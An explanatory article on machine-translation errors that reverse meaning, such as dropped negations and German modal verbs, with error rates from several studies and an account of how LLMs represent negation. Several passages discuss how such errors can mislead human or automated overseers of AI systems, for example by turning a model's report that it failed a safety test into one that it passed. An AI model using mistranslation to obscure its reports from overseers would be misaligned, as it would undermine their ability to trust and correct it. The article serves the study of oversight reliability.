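# Machine translation errors that reverse meaning, and the oversight of AI through translated text

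## What a meaning reversal is and when an overseer meets one

A meaning reversal is a machine translation error that makes the translation assert the opposite of the original. For example, a prohibition may become a permission, or a critic may become a supporter. Machine translation errors more often produce a clumsy phrase or a badly chosen word. Reversals matter most to people who cannot check the original, including those who supervise AI systems through translations from languages they do not read.

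An invented safety rule reads, "The operator must not disable the safety log." A correct French translation is "L'opérateur ne doit pas désactiver le journal de sécurité." If the machine drops "ne" and "pas", the sentence becomes "L'opérateur doit désactiver le journal de sécurité", which means that the operator must disable the safety log.

A French reader would see no sign of a translation error in the sentence. The grammar is right, "safety log" has a sensible French name, and every remaining word correctly translates a word in the English. Someone with both versions and some knowledge of both languages would notice the missing "not" immediately, but someone with only the French can only judge whether the instruction is plausible. That might be enough here, since an order to switch off a safety log sounds odd, but it would not be enough for "The operator must not restart the server during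 an audit", which could appear in a real manual with or without the "not".

### The terms

A neural translator is a neural network trained specifically to translate, using large collections of sentences paired with their translations. Meta's NLLB-200, which covers 200 languages, is one example. Neural translators have run most online translation services since about 2016. An LLM translator is a general large language model, like those behind chatbots, that someone prompts to translate, with an instruction as short as "Translate the following sentence into French." It doesn't need separate training in translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) attributes the ability to bilingual text that happens to be in the model's general training data, though developers may tune the model for translation afterwards.

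Polarity is whether a clause is affirmative ("The log is on") or negated ("The log is not on"). The word or word part that negates the clause is the negation cue. "Not" is the most obvious cue, but Morante and Sporleder (2012), in *Modality and Negation*, give examples from nearly every part of speech, including "avoid", "absence", "without", "nobody" and the ending of "motionless". A translator can therefore swap one cue for another without changing the meaning, so counting "not"s in the source and the translation is a poor test of whether the meaning survived. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) examined 49 translations from Chinese in which a simple word-matching program had found no negation, and 44 of them contained an antonym or a negative prefix, such as "dissatisfied" for "not satisfied".

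A cue also has a scope, the stretch of text it affects, which can reach back into an earlier sentence. Morante and Sporleder's example is "We thought we would find the book. This was not the case." If the machine leaves out the second sentence, the reader never learns that the book was not found. Leaving out part of the original is called under-translation, and the safety rule's missing "ne" and "pas" are a very small case of it.

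Modality is the expression of obligation, permission, possibility or certainty through words such as "must", "may" and "might". The same word can express more than one of these. In Morante and Sporleder's examples, "Kate must come in now" states an obligation, while "Kate must be at home now" is the speaker's guess about where she is. A translation can get modality wrong even when it preserves polarity. If the safety rule were translated as "The operator need not disable the safety log", the sentence would still contain a negation but would no longer forbid disabling the log.

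Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral towards something, which researchers call the target. *Stance Drift* (2026) gives these as the classic categories. Stance is easy to confuse with sentiment, the emotional tone of a text, but *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) explains that a text can sound positive and still be against its target. For example, "Wonderful news, the regulator has thrown out the proposal" is cheerful but against the proposal. A translation could keep the cheerful tone and lose the opposition, for instance by rendering "thrown out" as "put out". In *Biases in Translation*, Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026) treat stance as something a translator should leave unchanged, and test for it separately from general quality.

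The remaining terms describe ways to check a translation. A reference translation is a trusted human translation against which people compare a machine's output. For the safety rule, it would be the French sentence with "ne doit pas" in it. Overseers seldom have one, because anyone who did would have little use for the machine's output. Quality estimation (QE) programs predict how good a translation is from the original and the output alone. CometKiwi, for example, takes the English rule and the French output and returns a number between 0 and 1. A critical error detector instead gives a yes or no answer to whether the translation contains an error that seriously changes the meaning. Back-translation means translating the output back into the original language, so that a person who reads only that language can compare the result with the original. A faithful back-translation of the faulty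 French rule would read "The operator must disable the safety log", and the rule's English author would see the problem at once.

### Four ways to get a negation wrong

*It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) sorts the negation errors of neural translators into four types. Its four examples come from systems entered in the 2018 and 2019 competitions of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), and three of them were produced by the best system for their language pair.

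In a *negation omission*, the translation drops the negation cue. The reference translation of one Turkish sentence is "Don't run for public office, if you can't take heat from voters." The machine translated it as "if you can't take criticism from voters, you're a candidate for state duty". The Turkish marks the prohibition only with the last two letters of the final word, "olma". The English is slightly stiff, but only in "state duty", which is not where the error is.

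A *negation reversal* is subtler. In a Lithuanian news story, the lawyer for a dead motorcyclist's family asks for "reversal of the verdict of not guilty". In the machine translation, the lawyer asks "for the conviction to be lifted", which implies a conviction that never happened and puts the lawyer on the defendant's side. The Lithuanian sentence uses a single adjective meaning "acquitting" and has no separate word for "not". The faulty English has no "not" either, so a check for missing negation words would have missed the error.

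*Incorrect scope* means that the translation keeps the negation but attaches it to the wrong part of the sentence. Hossain and colleagues give an example from Finnish, in which the reference translation is "The reason is not the Last Judgment" and the machine's is "The last judgment is not the reason". This example is mild and debatable, because the Finnish sentence also begins with the last judgment and a reader could fairly prefer the machine's version. Scope errors can be much worse. "The operator must disable not the safety log but the alarm" and "The operator must disable the safety log, not the alarm" share nearly all their words but give opposite instructions.

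In the *mistranslation of a negated object*, the translation keeps the negation but gets the thing being negated wrong. For example, a German report that two people never exchanged personal details became "There was no exchange of personnel". This is a bad error, but the translation does not mean the opposite of the original. Of the four error types, omissions and what Hossain and colleagues call reversal usually reverse meaning in the sense used here, scope errors occasionally do, and mistranslated negated objects hardly ever do.

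Machine translation can also add a negation. *XNLIeu* (2024), a Basque dataset for testing whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, includes the English answer "No, I live off campus." The automatic Basque version turns the "no", which answered a question, into a negation of the statement after it, so the sentence means "I don't live off campus."

Most of these examples come from neural translators of 2018 and 2019, and Hossain and colleagues found outright contradictions to be rare even in those outputs. Current LLM translators do well on plain cases. The six open models that Nguyen and colleagues tested kept the polarity of everyday sentences at least 97% of the time when translating out of English and at least 93% of the time when translating into it. The types are still useful for describing what can go wrong, however often it happens.

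### Which errors count as critical

A lost negation is one of several ways a translation can do harm. In 2021 WMT ran a shared task, a competition on common data, in which teams built programs to flag sentences containing any critical error. Professional translators labelled the data using Specia's guidelines, *Critical error categories and examples*, which set out five categories. The translators worked with the original and the machine's output in two languages, but Specia shows the outputs translated back into English.

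| Category | Original | Machine's output, back in English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (hate, violence, profanity) | "You're a band of brothers" | "You're a band of bastards" |
| Health or safety risk | "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" | "Shake hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" |
| Named entities | "LG releases new smartphone" | "Samsung releases new smartphone" |
| Sentiment or negation | "Don't buy this product!" | "Do buy this product!" |
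| Numbers, units, times and dates | "The meeting is at 8am" | "The meeting is at 8pm" |

Most meaning reversals belong to the sentiment and negation category, which covers any output in which the machine adds or removes a negation, with or without an explicit negation word, or flips the sentiment of the sentence. A translation can reverse the meaning without dropping a "not". For example, "This is unbelievable" becomes "This is believable", and a complaint that others keep "reverting my edits" becomes a complaint that they keep "bringing back my edits". A reviewer's advice to throw a product in the garbage becomes advice to throw it in the basket, which on a shopping site means buying it.

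Specia also puts the replacement of "possibly" by "with certainty" in this category. This changes how strongly the writer vouches for the claim, though it isn't strictly a contradiction, because whatever is certain is also possible. It makes sense to call the error critical, because it can change what an overseer does next. If an AI system reports that a change to its code is "possibly safe" and the reader sees "certainly safe", the reader has no reason to look further. When reading results, it is still worth distinguishing this error, and those in the other four categories, from true reversals. Programs in the 2021 task only had to judge whether a sentence contained *any* critical error, so a program that was good at names and numbers could do well even if it was poor at negation.

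The category also excludes smaller changes in meaning. In Specia's view, translating "I never said this" as "I did not say this" is not a critical error, because the negation is weaker but the main meaning survives.

Other researchers draw the line between serious and minor errors in roughly the same place. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of LLM translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, found reversed polarity mainly among the major errors, along with missing passages, invented additions and actions attributed to the wrong person. Missing text was the most common of these. The minor errors were typically awkward phrasing and questionable terminology, which a reader can often see past. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues had professional linguists mark up machine-translated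 tests for AI models, and also separated accuracy errors from errors of fluency and style. Many accuracy errors do damage without reversing the meaning. In a Slovenian arithmetic problem, the translation changed cubic feet to cubic metres, which made the calculation wrong.

Reversals deserve separate treatment because an overseer has fewer ways to catch them. Someone who can't read Slovenian can still compare the numbers, and often the names, in a Slovenian text and its translation. Invented text tends to make a translation too long, and anyone who reads the output can see awkward wording. But a dropped "not" doesn't change the names, numbers or fluency, and it barely changes the length.

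### Where translation stands between an AI system and its overseer

An overseer is a person or an automated monitor that judges an AI system's behaviour from its text, and translation can affect that judgement at three points. First, it can alter the rules and test questions given to the system. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe a joint safety test for which government AI safety bodies translated English prompts into nine other languages, more than 6,000 prompts in all, using both people and machines, and had native speakers check the results. Second, translation can alter the system's outputs. If an English-speaking reviewer reads a machine translation of a Telugu reply, a refusal that has lost its "not" looks like consent. Third, a program may be what reads the translated output. *Measuring Political Stance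 and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used a second model to classify the English outputs of the models under test. It says machine translation may have shifted the meaning of both the prompts and those outputs, but describes this as unlikely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, is more worried. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which covers tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking dangers, advises against relying solely on machine-translated English tests or on unvalidated LLM judges. None of these documents reports a case in which a reversed sentence misled an overseer. The concern is an inference from what translators do with other kinds of text, and the consequences would depend on where the reversal occurred. If a rule against disabling the safety log lost its "not"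 before reaching the system, an obedient system would switch off the log. If the system's own report, "I did not disable the safety log", lost its "not" in translation, the overseer would blame a system that had kept the rule.

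## Negation: how often translators lose it, and why

Researchers have found that machine translation loses or garbles the negation in anywhere from fewer than one in a hundred negated sentences to about one in six. Much of that range comes from differences in the languages chosen, the age of the translation systems and what the researchers counted as an error. They tested news, short everyday sentences, detective stories and Buddhist scripture, but no AI policies or safety reports.

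### The systems of 2018 and 2019

Hossain and colleagues studied all the systems entered in the WMT news translation competitions of 2018 and 2019, which covered 17 translation directions (Turkish to English and English to Turkish count as two). People had scored the outputs from 0 to 100 for the competitions. Because some scorers are harsher than others, WMT converts each score to the number of standard deviations above or below that scorer's average, then averages the results across sentences. Hossain and colleagues took the best system in each direction and compared its average on negated sentences with its average on all sentences.

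A program that spots English negation cues identified the negated sentences. For translation out of English it searched the original, and for translation into English it searched the reference translation. The second method is approximate because a Spanish sentence containing "no" can be correctly translated without a negation, as in "The thief only worried when the police arrived". By this count, 9.6% to 20% of the test sentences contained a negation, compared with 23% to 29% in online reviews and 27% to 30% in transcripts of conversation. Negation therefore counted for less in the competitions than it would in much ordinary text.

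The best Turkish-to-English system scored 68.9% lower on negated sentences than on all sentences. The drop was 60.3% for Lithuanian and 46.7% for Gujarati, both into English. But scores were higher for negated sentences translated from Finnish (by 45.8%, in 2018), Kazakh (20.7%) and Chinese (15.7%).

These are differences in quality scores, so they don't measure how often a meaning was reversed. A scorer may mark a negated sentence down for clumsy word order even when the negation is correct. The percentages also look more dramatic than the changes in score. The Turkish average fell from 0.045 to 0.014, about 0.03 of a standard deviation, which is a large percentage only because the starting score was close to zero. Lithuanian fell from 0.234 to 0.093, a smaller percentage but more than four times as many points.

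Sentence length is another possible explanation, since negated sentences were usually a few words longer and long sentences tend to be harder to translate. Hossain and colleagues repeated the comparison using only sentences of roughly average length and got similar results, except in translation from English to Finnish.

Systems also ranked differently on negated sentences than they did overall. Among the 13 systems that translated Russian into English in 2019, the one ranked sixth overall came last on negated sentences, and the one ranked ninth came third. Someone who chose a system by its overall score could have chosen a poor one for translating a list of prohibitions.

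The study also includes a manual count, which is much closer to an error rate. The researchers compared translations into English with reference translations and marked every sentence with a glaring negation-related error in meaning. They found such errors in 17.2% of 460 sentences from Turkish, 11.0% of 164 from Lithuanian, 8.3% of 218 from Russian, 7.5% of 281 from German and 2.7% of 185 from Finnish. These figures still overstate reversals, because they include sentences where the negation survived but the words it applied to were mistranslated.

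Turkish may be six times worse than Finnish because it puts its negation inside the verb. In "unut-ma-di-m", part of a sentence meaning "I have not forgotten you", the negation is "ma", which sits between the stem and the endings and changes form with its surroundings. Finnish uses a separate negative verb, as in "ei epäillä", "is not suspected". Of the 185 Finnish sentences, 175 contained a cue so plain that people who didn't know Finnish could find it, and Hossain and colleagues suspect that it was easy for the translators to detect too. More generally, they propose that translators do better when a language negates the way English does. This fits four of the five languages but not Finnish, so it is only a reasonable guess.

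### Dropped cues in neural translators

In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) checked by hand how neural translators handled each negation cue. They trained the translators themselves, on 5.9 million sentence pairs for English and German and 24.7 million for English and Chinese. The German test sentences were a random selection of sentences containing negation. The Chinese ones came from Sherlock Holmes stories in which linguists had already marked the negations. The "right" column below includes cues that the translator correctly rephrased, such as "dissatisfied" for "not satisfied".

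| Direction | Cues checked | Right | Attached to the wrong words | Negated thing wrong, or meaning reversed | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 278 | 266 (95.7%) | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| German to English | 250 | 237 (94.8%) | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| English to Chinese | 437 | 408 (93.4%) | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| Chinese to English | 563 | 516 (91.7%) | 3 | 21 | 23 |

Tang and colleagues correctly conclude that under-translation, here the dropping of a negation cue, is the main error in three of the four directions. The margin is narrow from Chinese to English, and the translators dropped no cues when translating from German to English. Across all four directions, they dropped 46 of 1,528 cues, or 3.0%, and made 45 errors in another category, which includes both true reversals and sentences that negate the wrong verb. If nearly every dropped cue reverses its sentence, the reversal rate for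 these translators was between 3% and 6%.

An earlier evaluation of neural translation had found only two negation mistakes in 130 sentences. Tang and colleagues put the difference down partly to their larger test and partly to their stricter checking, which covered the negated words as well as the cue.

They also ran a test that required no translating. They gave the network an original sentence and two candidate translations, one correct and one with a negation deleted or wrongly added, and recorded which it rated as more probable. For English to Chinese, the network rated the correct translation higher 99.0% of the time when the other had an extra negation, but only 92.1% of the time when the other was missing one. Networks translating into German also made more errors when the negation was missing.

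A neural translator has an encoder, which processes the original, and a decoder, which produces the translation word by word. The researchers suspected that information about the negation might not be reaching the decoder, so they traced it through the network in two ways. They examined the attention weights, which set how much each step draws on each earlier word, and they used a more elaborate calculation that treats the layers as a system of pipes and works out how much can flow from one end to the other. Neither method revealed a fault that could explain the dropped cues or help detect them.

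They then trained small classifiers to detect negation from the network's internal states alone. These states held a lot of information about negation, though more in the encoder than in the decoder. So the network usually represented the negation internally, but its translations still sometimes left it out.

Tang and colleagues' most promising explanation was the training data. Human translators often rephrase a negation, so a Chinese sentence with a "not" in it may be paired with an English sentence without one. Tang and colleagues estimated that roughly 17.4% of their Chinese–English data had such mismatches. A network trained on these pairs could learn that a negation cue in one language doesn't need a counterpart in the other. That works if it translates "not satisfied" as "dissatisfied", but reverses the meaning if it chooses "satisfied". The results by language fit this explanation.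 The system rephrased 11.6% of cues when translating from Chinese, where it also made the most errors, but only 2.0% when translating from German. The explanation is still a hypothesis. Tang and colleagues suggested removing mismatched pairs from the training data, though this would also discard many good translations.

### LLM translators in October 2026

In the most recent measurement, by Nguyen and colleagues, six models kept polarity at least 97% of the time when translating from English and 93% when translating into it. The models were Gemma 3 in three sizes, two versions of Qwen, and Llama 3.1. They have between 1 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

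The test set started from 1,012 sentences already available in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The researchers kept those of 6 to 30 English words with straightforward negation or none. One LLM then wrote an opposite version of each sentence in all four languages. For example, it paired "Schneider testified via videolink" with a sentence saying he did not testify. A second LLM checked that each new sentence was natural, that it negated the main verb, and that nothing else had changed. The final set contains the 216 items that passed in every language.

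The second LLM labelled the main clause of each translation as affirmative or negated, and the researchers compared the label with the original. A missing clause, a refusal to translate, output in the wrong language or an ambiguous negation also counted as failures. The failure rates of 3% and 7% in the weakest results are therefore upper limits on the rate of reversals for these sentences. The models did slightly worse on negated sentences than on affirmative ones.

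Another part of the study suggests how low the true rate might be. Six models each translated 100 short negated sentences from Chinese, and a word-matching program found no negation in 49 of the 600 translations. But 44 of those 49 had only rephrased the negation, so at most five of the 600 (0.8%) had lost it.

Machine translation of negation has probably improved since Tang and colleagues' study, but comparing these figures with theirs can't establish that, because the newer test is easier. It excludes sentences with "never" or "nothing", sentences whose negation might have a different scope in another language, and sentences with verbs like "think", where "I don't think it is safe" normally means "I think it is unsafe". It also judges only main clauses, so a translation of "The operator, who had not read the manual, restarted the server" would pass even if it dropped the "not".

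LLMs' poor reputation with negation comes largely from tasks other than translation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models, both open and closed, gave the same answer to a question and its negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. Asked what is *not* the capital of Spain, a model may still answer "Madrid". To get this right, it has to suppress the obvious answer and find another. A translator only has to carry the negation from the source sentence into the translation and doesn't need to know the capital of Spain, so the high failure rates on questions are weak evidence about translation.

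### How an LLM carries a negation across

Nguyen and colleagues also worked out how their models represent negation. As a model processes a sentence, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word, and each layer of the network updates them. A direction is a particular pattern of change across all these numbers, like a direction on a map but with thousands of dimensions. The researchers asked whether some direction means "negated".

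They began with 150 pairs of short sentences in each language that differed only in polarity, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They gave both to the model with an instruction to translate, and recorded the activations at a chosen layer, at the verb or other word being negated. Subtracting the affirmative activations from the negated ones cancels out most of what the sentences share, such as the chapter and the evening. Averaging over all the pairs removes more of the accidental differences and leaves the negation direction:

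d = average of (h_negated − h_affirmative)

Here h stands for the activations. A difference like this might only accompany negation without doing anything, so the next step was to interfere. While the model processed a new sentence, the researchers changed its activations to

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength of the push. A positive α should add a negation to the translation and a negative one should remove it. They counted a success only if the translation changed polarity, stayed in the right language, was not gibberish and otherwise kept its content.

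Within a single language, adding the direction negated 60% to 99% of affirmative sentences, depending on the model and language, and subtracting it removed the negation in 74.5% to 100% of negated ones. The direction also seems to capture more than the word "not". Subtracting it reversed 30 of the 44 translations that had used an antonym or prefix, turning "unwilling to participate" into "want to participate", for example.

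The directions from different languages were similar. Every pair of languages had a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.82, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The direction from English sentences alone could also control negation in the others. Across the four languages, it removed negations from 77% to 99% of sentences and succeeded in adding them to 48% to 100%. The researchers also tested it in three models on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, none of which they had used to find the direction, and it succeeded at least 85% of the time.

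Nguyen and colleagues narrowed the mechanism down further with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In each of the three models they examined this way, a single feature was enough to change polarity in most sentences. One Gemma feature responds mainly to the negation words themselves, whether English "not", French "pas" or Vietnamese "không".

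On this account, an LLM translator converts the French "ne … pas" into a largely language-neutral signal that the clause is negated, then expresses the negation as the target language requires, rather than matching "ne … pas" to "not" as a phrasebook would. That would explain how it handles grammars as different as French and Chinese, and perhaps also why rephrasing causes it fewer problems.

The experiments don't show why a model loses a negation when its activations are left alone. Nobody has yet reported whether the signal is weak or absent in sentences that go wrong on their own, though that is the obvious thing to check. The nearest evidence comes from a control experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues pushed the activations just as hard in random directions, to test whether the direction mattered. These random pushes typically added no negations, but they removed up to 8%, with the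 most lost by the smallest Gemma model translating from Chinese. In the Qwen and Llama models they removed 1% at most. Some of the removals may be harmless, since the program that counted them looked for negation words and could have mistaken "unclear" for a lost "not".

Still, Tang and colleagues found the same tendency five years earlier in a different kind of translator, which also lost negations more easily than it added them. An overseer can't assume that these errors will mostly be false alarms, because losing a "not" can also hide a problem. It would turn "The model did not disable the log" into an accusation, but it would turn "The model did not pass the safety test" into a report that the model passed.

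### Frontier models, small languages, double negatives and long texts

Nobody seems to have published a rate of lost negations per negated sentence for the strongest commercial models. The closest evidence is *From Outliers to Errors*, the audit of translations from Pali. In May 2026, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each translated 1,700 passages, for a total of 6,800 translations. A program measured each translation's distance from three published human translations of the same passage. A panel of three other LLMs then reviewed the 1,203 most distant translations and found 18 major errors of negation or polarity. Grok made 13 of them. The other three models made the remaining five in 5,100 translations, or about one per thousand translations.

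That number is encouraging, but it is a minimum. The panel never saw the other 5,597 translations, and a passage missing one "not" may still be too close to the human versions to be selected. One of the audit's authors checked 200 translations from below the cut-off and found major errors of some kind in three. The panel also caught only two-thirds of the major errors that the author had marked in a larger sample. The audit does not report how many passages contained a negation, so its count cannot be converted into a rate per negated sentence. The human translations are also freely available online, so the models may have been trained on them, which would not be true of a company's internal reports.

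Pali at least has a count, but most languages with little training data have nothing comparable for current models. Rehlinger (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Linguistic Evaluation of Low-Resource Luxembourgish–English MT*, built 896 test items in 12 categories, from false friends to verb tenses, and GPT-5 got 80.6% of them right. Negation is not one of the categories. One of the published examples does contain "keng", meaning "no", in a sentence about not having to buy apples. All three models in the study misunderstood the idiom at the start of that sentence but kept the negation, though one example is too little evidence to estimate how often they lose it.

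Double negation has no published rate either, and its two forms call for opposite treatment. In English, two negatives usually cancel out, so "not impossible" means possible. In Russian, a word like "nothing" requires a second negative on the verb, and the two together make a single negation. Hossain and colleagues quote a Russian speaker whose words mean "There was nothing I could do". A word-for-word translation would be "I could not do nothing", which in standard English means that he had to act. Their 8.3% error rate for Russian may include such cases, but they don't report them separately. Nguyen and colleagues excluded such cases by using only the plainest negation in each language, which left out French words such as "rien" (nothing) and "jamais" (never).

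Translation errors are harder to measure in long documents than in single sentences, and the evidence on long documents concerns missing text in general rather than negation in particular. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) reports that LLMs are prone to leave out significant content when the input is long, for example over 4,000 tokens, or around 3,000 English words. In *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025), a small Llama model translated whole documents in one go, and its versions of the ten longest were clearly shorter than the human references. Giving it the text in pieces reduced the problem. When a whole sentence disappears, its negation goes too. Often this only removes a rule, but if the missing sentence was "This exception does not apply to audits", the exception will appear to cover audits.

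Automated checking also gets worse with length. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) found that LLM judges pick out significantly fewer errors when they assess a whole document at once than when they assess it in smaller segments. A low error count from such a judge could therefore reflect the length of the text rather than the quality of the translation.

### From one sentence to a whole document

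An overseer usually reads a document, not a sentence, and small risks add up. Suppose that a translator loses the negation in 1% of negated sentences, and that each loss is independent of the others. The chance that one such sentence survives is 0.99, and the chance that 30 all survive is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, which is 0.74. That leaves a 26% chance of at least one lost negation. In general, for a loss rate p and n negated sentences,

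P(at least one loss) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At the rates Hossain and colleagues found in news, a text of roughly 150 to 310 sentences would contain 30 negated ones. A safety policy might well reach 30 in fewer sentences, since much of it consists of prohibitions.

The 1% is an assumption, chosen because it is close to the 0.8% ceiling in the short Chinese sentences. Other rates give very different answers:

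| Loss rate per negated sentence | 10 negated sentences | 30 negated sentences | 100 negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 60% | 95% |

The bottom row corresponds to the share of negation cues dropped by the translators that Tang and colleagues studied. The top row is what one might hope for from a frontier model in a major language, though no study has confirmed it.

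Independence is also an assumption, and probably a false one. A policy repeats its phrasing, so a translator that mishandles one "under no circumstances may" is likely to mishandle the next. Such clustering makes an error-free document more likely, but a document with one error probably has several. At a 1% loss rate, the chance of at least one loss among 30 sentences ranges from 1%, if the sentences only ever fail all together, to 30%, if no two ever fail together. The expected number of losses is 0.3 per document in every case.

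A translator would have to lose fewer than about one negation in 585 to keep the chance of a loss in 30 negated sentences below 5%, again assuming independence. Existing tests are too small to show a rate that low for a particular language pair. Even if a translator got all 216 of Nguyen and colleagues' negated sentences right, its true loss rate could be as high as 1.4% by the usual 95% standard, which would mean a 34% chance of a loss in the same 30 sentences.

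## Obligation, permission and possibility in translated rules

Error rates for plain negation exclude mistakes in the modal verb, such as translating "must not" as "need not". Both phrases are negated, so a polarity check like the one Nguyen and colleagues used would accept either as a translation of the other.

### Duty and likelihood

In the rules that overseers read, modal verbs express duty and permission, which linguists call deontic modality. The strength of a duty depends on the verb. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "You should brush your teeth" with "You must return library books". In risk statements, modal verbs express likelihood, or epistemic modality, as in "The model might leak personal data".

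A translation can change the strength of an obligation or a possibility. If "must" becomes "should", a requirement turns into advice, and if "might" becomes "will", a risk turns into a forecast. These changes don't strictly contradict the original, and neither does Specia's example of "possibly" becoming "with certainty". Outright reversals mostly happen when a modal verb is combined with a negation, because the meaning then depends on which applies to the other.

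Logicians write O(p) for "p is obligatory", P(p) for "p is permitted" and ¬ for "not". If p stands for "the operator reports the incident", then:

- O(¬p), which is the same as ¬P(p), means that the operator must not report it.
- ¬O(p), which is the same as P(¬p), means that the operator need not report it.

The first is a duty not to report, and the second is the absence of a duty to report. The two are logically compatible, since nobody has a duty to do what the rules forbid. But people who write "need not" normally mean that the operator is free to report, and a ban contradicts that.

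### The German "muss nicht"

German and English attach "not" to "must" in different ways, as many learners of either language discover.

| German | Word for word | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Der Betreiber muss den Vorfall melden. | The operator must report the incident. | The operator must report it. |
| Der Betreiber muss den Vorfall nicht melden. | The operator must not report the incident. | The operator need not report it. |
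| Der Betreiber darf den Vorfall melden. | The operator may report the incident. | The operator may report it. |
| Der Betreiber darf den Vorfall nicht melden. | The operator may not report the incident. | The operator must not report it. |

In the second row, every German word has its usual English counterpart, but the translation turns an exemption from reporting into a ban on it. The same mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. If "The operator must not disable the alarm" is translated into German with "muss nicht", the German staff will think they may disable the alarm. Back-translation could hide this error, because a program that makes the same mistake both ways turns "must not" into "muss nicht" and then back into "must not", so the English author sees a perfect match.

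German modal verbs can also show how far a writer vouches for a claim. "Das Modell soll den Test bestanden haben" means the model has reportedly passed the test. The word-for-word translation is "The model should have passed the test", which in English suggests that it failed. "Das Unternehmen will das Modell getestet haben" means the company claims to have tested the model, but it looks like "The company will have tested the model".

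Neural and LLM translators don't work word by word, so these examples illustrate the possible errors without indicating how common they are.

### "May not" and "shall"

In English, "The system may not alert the operator" can be a rule forbidding alerts or a warning that an alert might not come. A German translator has to choose between "darf nicht" for the ban and something like "möglicherweise nicht" for the warning. The context usually makes the meaning clear. In a lease, "may not" is nearly always a ban, but an AI safety report can contain both rules for a system and descriptions of its failures.

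"Shall" is harder still. Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, had crowd workers mark the wording that created each duty or right in 23 English lease agreements. The workers had passed a qualification test, and they judged each sentence from one party's point of view at a time. "Tenant shall pay the rent" is an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord. "Shall" made up 44.6% of the wording they marked.

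| Type | Effect on the party | Typical wording | Times marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | must do it | "shall", "agrees" | 2,592 |
| Entitlement | has a right to it | "shall", "shall be entitled to" | 1,735 |
| Permission | may do it | "may", "is permitted" | 474 |
| Prohibition | must not do it | "shall not", "may not" | 427 |
| No obligation | need not do it | "shall not be required to", "shall not be liable" | 387 |
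| No entitlement | has no right to it | "shall have no right to" | 349 |

Exemptions were almost as common in these leases as prohibitions, and both often use "shall not". For example, "The landlord shall not be required to repair the roof" is an exemption. If a translator keeps the "not" but leaves out "be required to", the sentence becomes a prohibition, "The landlord shall not repair the roof".

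About a fifth of the marked wording (20.3%) had no modal verb, as in "agrees" or "is responsible for". A program that only checked whether each "must" and "may" had a counterpart in the translation would miss these. When several workers judged the same sentences, their agreement on the type was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some disagreements over a translated clause will therefore be about what the original means.

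### Modal verbs in the test suites of 2019 and 2020

Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence have scored modal verbs separately with a test suite, which is a set of sentences chosen to test particular points of language. *Linguistic evaluation of German-English Machine Translation using a Test Suite* (Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues, 2019) applied it to 16 systems that translated German into English for that year's WMT competition, and scored 5,393 sentences. *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues, 2020) scored 11 systems on 5,514 sentences. These results predate LLM translators and are now mainly of historical interest.

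Both editions cover 107 phenomena, from idioms to commas. For each one, a linguist wrote or selected German sentences likely to cause errors, then wrote text patterns that matched correct or incorrect English translations. A program compared each system's output with the patterns. When an output matched neither kind of pattern, or both, a person judged it. This took about 70 hours in 2019 and 45 in 2020. A system's score is the percentage of sentences it translated correctly.

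Modal verbs appear in 2,841 sentences of the 2020 suite, just over half, and 1,401 of those are negated. The table gives the 2020 scores, with forms of "müssen" added as examples.

| Verb form | Modal verb, average | Negated modal verb, average | Negated modal verb, best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present ("muss", must) | 87.4% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Simple past ("musste", had to) | 93.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
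| Perfect ("hat … müssen", has had to) | 68.6% | 74.0% | 95.9% |
| Pluperfect ("hatte … müssen", had had to) | 23.2% | 16.4% | 36.1% |
| Future ("wird … müssen", will have to) | 74.6% | 77.1% | 92.8% |
| Conditional ("würde … müssen", would have to) | 71.6% | 72.7% | 85.6% |
| Short conditional ("müsste", would have to) | 69.9% | 70.5% | 81.6% |
| Past conditional ("hätte … müssen", would have had to) | 53.2% | 54.9% | 73.7% |

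The 2019 averages were similar, with 86.7% for modal verbs in the present and 28.5% in the pluperfect.

The suite also fails translations for the wrong tense, so the 16.4% does not mean that translators reversed five rules out of six. For example, the suite counts "They were sleeping" as an error for "Sie hatten geschlafen" ("They had slept"). By that standard, a translator that turned "The operator had not had to report the incident" into "The operator did not have to report the incident" would fail, even though the translation keeps the exemption.

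Tense probably explains most of the failures. Negated modal verbs scored 92.4% in the simple past and 16.4% in the pluperfect, so combining a modal with "nicht" can't have been the main difficulty. In six of the eight forms, the average was higher with negation than without.

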